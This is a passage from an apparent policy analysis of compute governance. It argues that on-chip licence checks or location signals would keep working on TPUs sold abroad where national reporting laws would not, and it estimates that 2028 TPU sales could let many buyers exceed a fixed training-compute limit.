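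Mandatory reporting fails in the same way abroad. American law cannot make Huawei or its customers report anything, and China's government would decide what they told anyone else. A TPU system in a third country would be subject mainly to that country's laws, which may not regulate training runs.

A licence check or location signal built into a TPU still works after the chip is sold to a buyer in another country, provided that the new owner can't disable it, whereas a national reporting law stops applying once the chip leaves the country. American export rules do apply abroad, and the Chip Security Act would strengthen them, so TPUs sold to foreign buyers could be monitored more closely than those Google keeps at home. But those rules cover where a chip is, so a buyer in an approved country could still use it for a run that an agreement prohibits.

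Parekh cites an analyst's estimate that TPU sales will reach $138 billion in 2028. At about $25,000 per chip, the price in Anthropic's first contract, that would buy 5.5 million TPUv7s, or almost 13 million H100e. This is more than three times the entire TPU fleet of late 2025. Prices and chips will have changed by 2028, and a forecast two years out could easily be wrong by half. But even half that amount, divided evenly among ten buyers, would give each about 630,000 H100e, more than the 2026 run needs.

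If the trend continued, a run of that size would be well behind the frontier by 2028, so ten such buyers could not all train the world's best model, but each could exceed a fixed limit of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A regulator who now has to watch Google would then have to watch every buyer. If Google added a feature only in 2028, the chips it had already sold would not have it.
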